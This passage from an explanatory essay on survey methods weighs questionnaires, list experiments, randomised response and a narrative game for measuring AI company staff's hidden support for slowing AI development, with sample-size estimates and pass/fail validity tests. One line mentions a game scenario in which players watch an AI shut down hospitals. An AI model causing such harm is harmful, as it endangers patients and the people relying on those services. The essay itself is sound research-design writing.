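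The full study is feasible with the public. It needs 7,600 people: 400 for each questionnaire, 2,000 for the list, 2,400 for the text and 2,400 for the full game. Prolific has about 168,000 active workers in the US, Britain and Canada, and Sehgal and colleagues recruited their 2,500 participants in a day. Few participants are likely to let a chatbot answer for them, since AI help appeared in only 1% of the 712,930 submissions examined. Some risk remains, because more than half of the affected submissions included AI answers to subjective questions, such as those about attitudes.

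The same design is too imprecise for a single lab. If a company has 1,000 staff and 14% volunteer, as in the interviews by Field and colleagues, the researcher has 140 people, or about 23 per group. The standard error would be about 10 percentage points for a questionnaire and 44 for the list, so the list's confidence interval would extend below 0% and above 100%. Even if all 1,000 took part, the list's standard error would be about 16 points.

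A lab study should therefore have only two groups, such as an anonymous questionnaire and a plain-text game. With 70 people in each group, it could reliably detect a gap of about 24 points. If everyone also takes the survey beforehand, and their earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers would lower the detectable gap to about 17 points. The public study would already have shown whether taking a survey first changes how people vote. Combining data from several companies would help more, but it would hide differences between them.

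### Why more worry is not more honesty

When researchers can't check answers against the truth, they often assume that the method giving the highest estimate of an embarrassing behaviour is the most accurate. Höglinger and Jann, in *More is not always better*, tested this assumption on 6,505 online workers who could win $2 by cheating at dice. They then asked the workers, either directly or through one of three kinds of randomised response, whether they had cheated.

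In one game, workers predicted a roll and then reported whether they had been right, so nobody could catch them cheating. About 25% cheated, but fewer than 5% admitted it when asked directly. The crosswise model gave a closer estimate, a little over 15%, but it also misclassified about 11% of the honest players as cheats.

The other game recorded each roll, so Höglinger and Jann could check every answer. About 5% of players had cheated, and the direct question gave an accurate estimate of this. The crosswise model overestimated cheating by about 8 percentage points. Neither of the other two kinds of randomised response did better than a direct question in either game.

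Careless answers can produce such errors, just as careless play can in a game. Someone who answers the crosswise question at random counts, on average, as half a "yes". If only 5% of staff favour a slowdown and a fifth of respondents answer at random, the estimate will be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. The researcher would think she had found a hidden group nearly twice the size of the visible one, when the extra 9 percentage points came entirely from random answers.

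This also weakens some of the older evidence for randomised response. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) combined six studies that could check people's answers against records, and found 38% wrong answers with randomised response, compared with 49% with other methods. But these studies counted only false denials, so the error rates would not show whether a method made innocent people look guilty.

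Indirect methods can also make people more suspicious. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn that these methods sometimes fail because they confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. An engineer who has to toss a coin before answering may wonder what the researcher is so worried about. Bursztyn and colleagues add that the wish to look good can distort an experiment's measured effect. Players who have just watched an AI shut down hospitals can guess what a worried researcher hopes to hear, so some of the 11 points for the story may come from politeness.

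Staff whose leaders encourage worry about AI risk may overstate their support for a slowdown, so a game that made them more honest would record less support.

A simple check is to include a statement that people tend to claim falsely, such as "I have read my company's safety policy from beginning to end". Walzenbach and Hinz, in *Pouring water into wine*, point out that earlier tests of the crosswise model mostly asked about bad behaviour, where more honesty and more confusion both raise the estimate. More honesty should lower the estimate for the safety policy statement, but confusion will still tend to raise it if fewer than half of respondents have really read the policy.

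### Passing and failing

The researcher should publish the criteria, like the scoring rule, before anyone plays. The thresholds here are judgements, and a study with higher stakes might need stricter ones.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Scores from two sessions a month apart correlate at 0.7 or more | Below 0.5 |
| Candour | Where named and anonymous answers differ, the game agrees with the anonymous ones | The game agrees with the named ones |
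| Story | Changing the ending moves the result by less than 5 points | Changing it moves the result by 10 points or more |
| Immersion | The full game and the text differ by about the same amount for staff and the public | The effect is clearly larger in one group |
| Completion | The shares who finish each version are within 5 points | They differ by more than 10 points |
| Later behaviour | Game choices improve predictions based on the questionnaire | They add nothing |

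If a result falls between the two thresholds, the researcher needs more data or a revised game. In the invented study, the endings are 22 points apart, so the game fails the story test. The designer could hold the vote before the ending and retest the game. The result for immersion is inconclusive until the researcher has tested enough staff, which may never happen at a single company.

Predicting later behaviour is the most demanding test, because the other five only compare answers with other answers. A month after the game, the researcher could give each participant a $2 bonus to keep or donate. The recipients on offer should include both a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules and one that campaigns for faster development. With only the first, generous people would be mistaken for people worried about AI. The researcher could also invite participants to sign a petition for or against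 the bill.

The game has to predict these acts better than the survey does on its own. Among people who supported the bill in the survey before the game, 24% of those who voted for it in the game might later donate to the campaign for stricter rules, compared with 12% of those who voted against it. If so, the game measured something that the survey missed. Detecting that difference takes about 160 people in each group.

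The public study could supply them. It has 4,800 readers and players, half of whom took the survey. If half of those 2,400 supported the bill and a fifth of the supporters then voted against it, 240 people would have changed sides.

Public behaviour is a poor test of the game for AI company staff. An engineer who hides her worry from her manager will probably also keep her name off an open letter. A questionnaire that records her name, which she would answer just as cautiously, could predict whether she signs better than a game that measures her worry accurately. The researcher should therefore test the game against private acts. Staff could donate their bonus through the same anonymous code they used to play. The follow-up survey could also ask whether they have raised a safety concern at work since the game, without asking what it was about.

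But such acts are rare. If 5% of 140 players raise a concern within a few months, the researcher will have seven cases, too few to show whether the game's results predicted them. She would need volunteers from several companies, or several years of follow-up, during which the companies' positions on AI risk may change.
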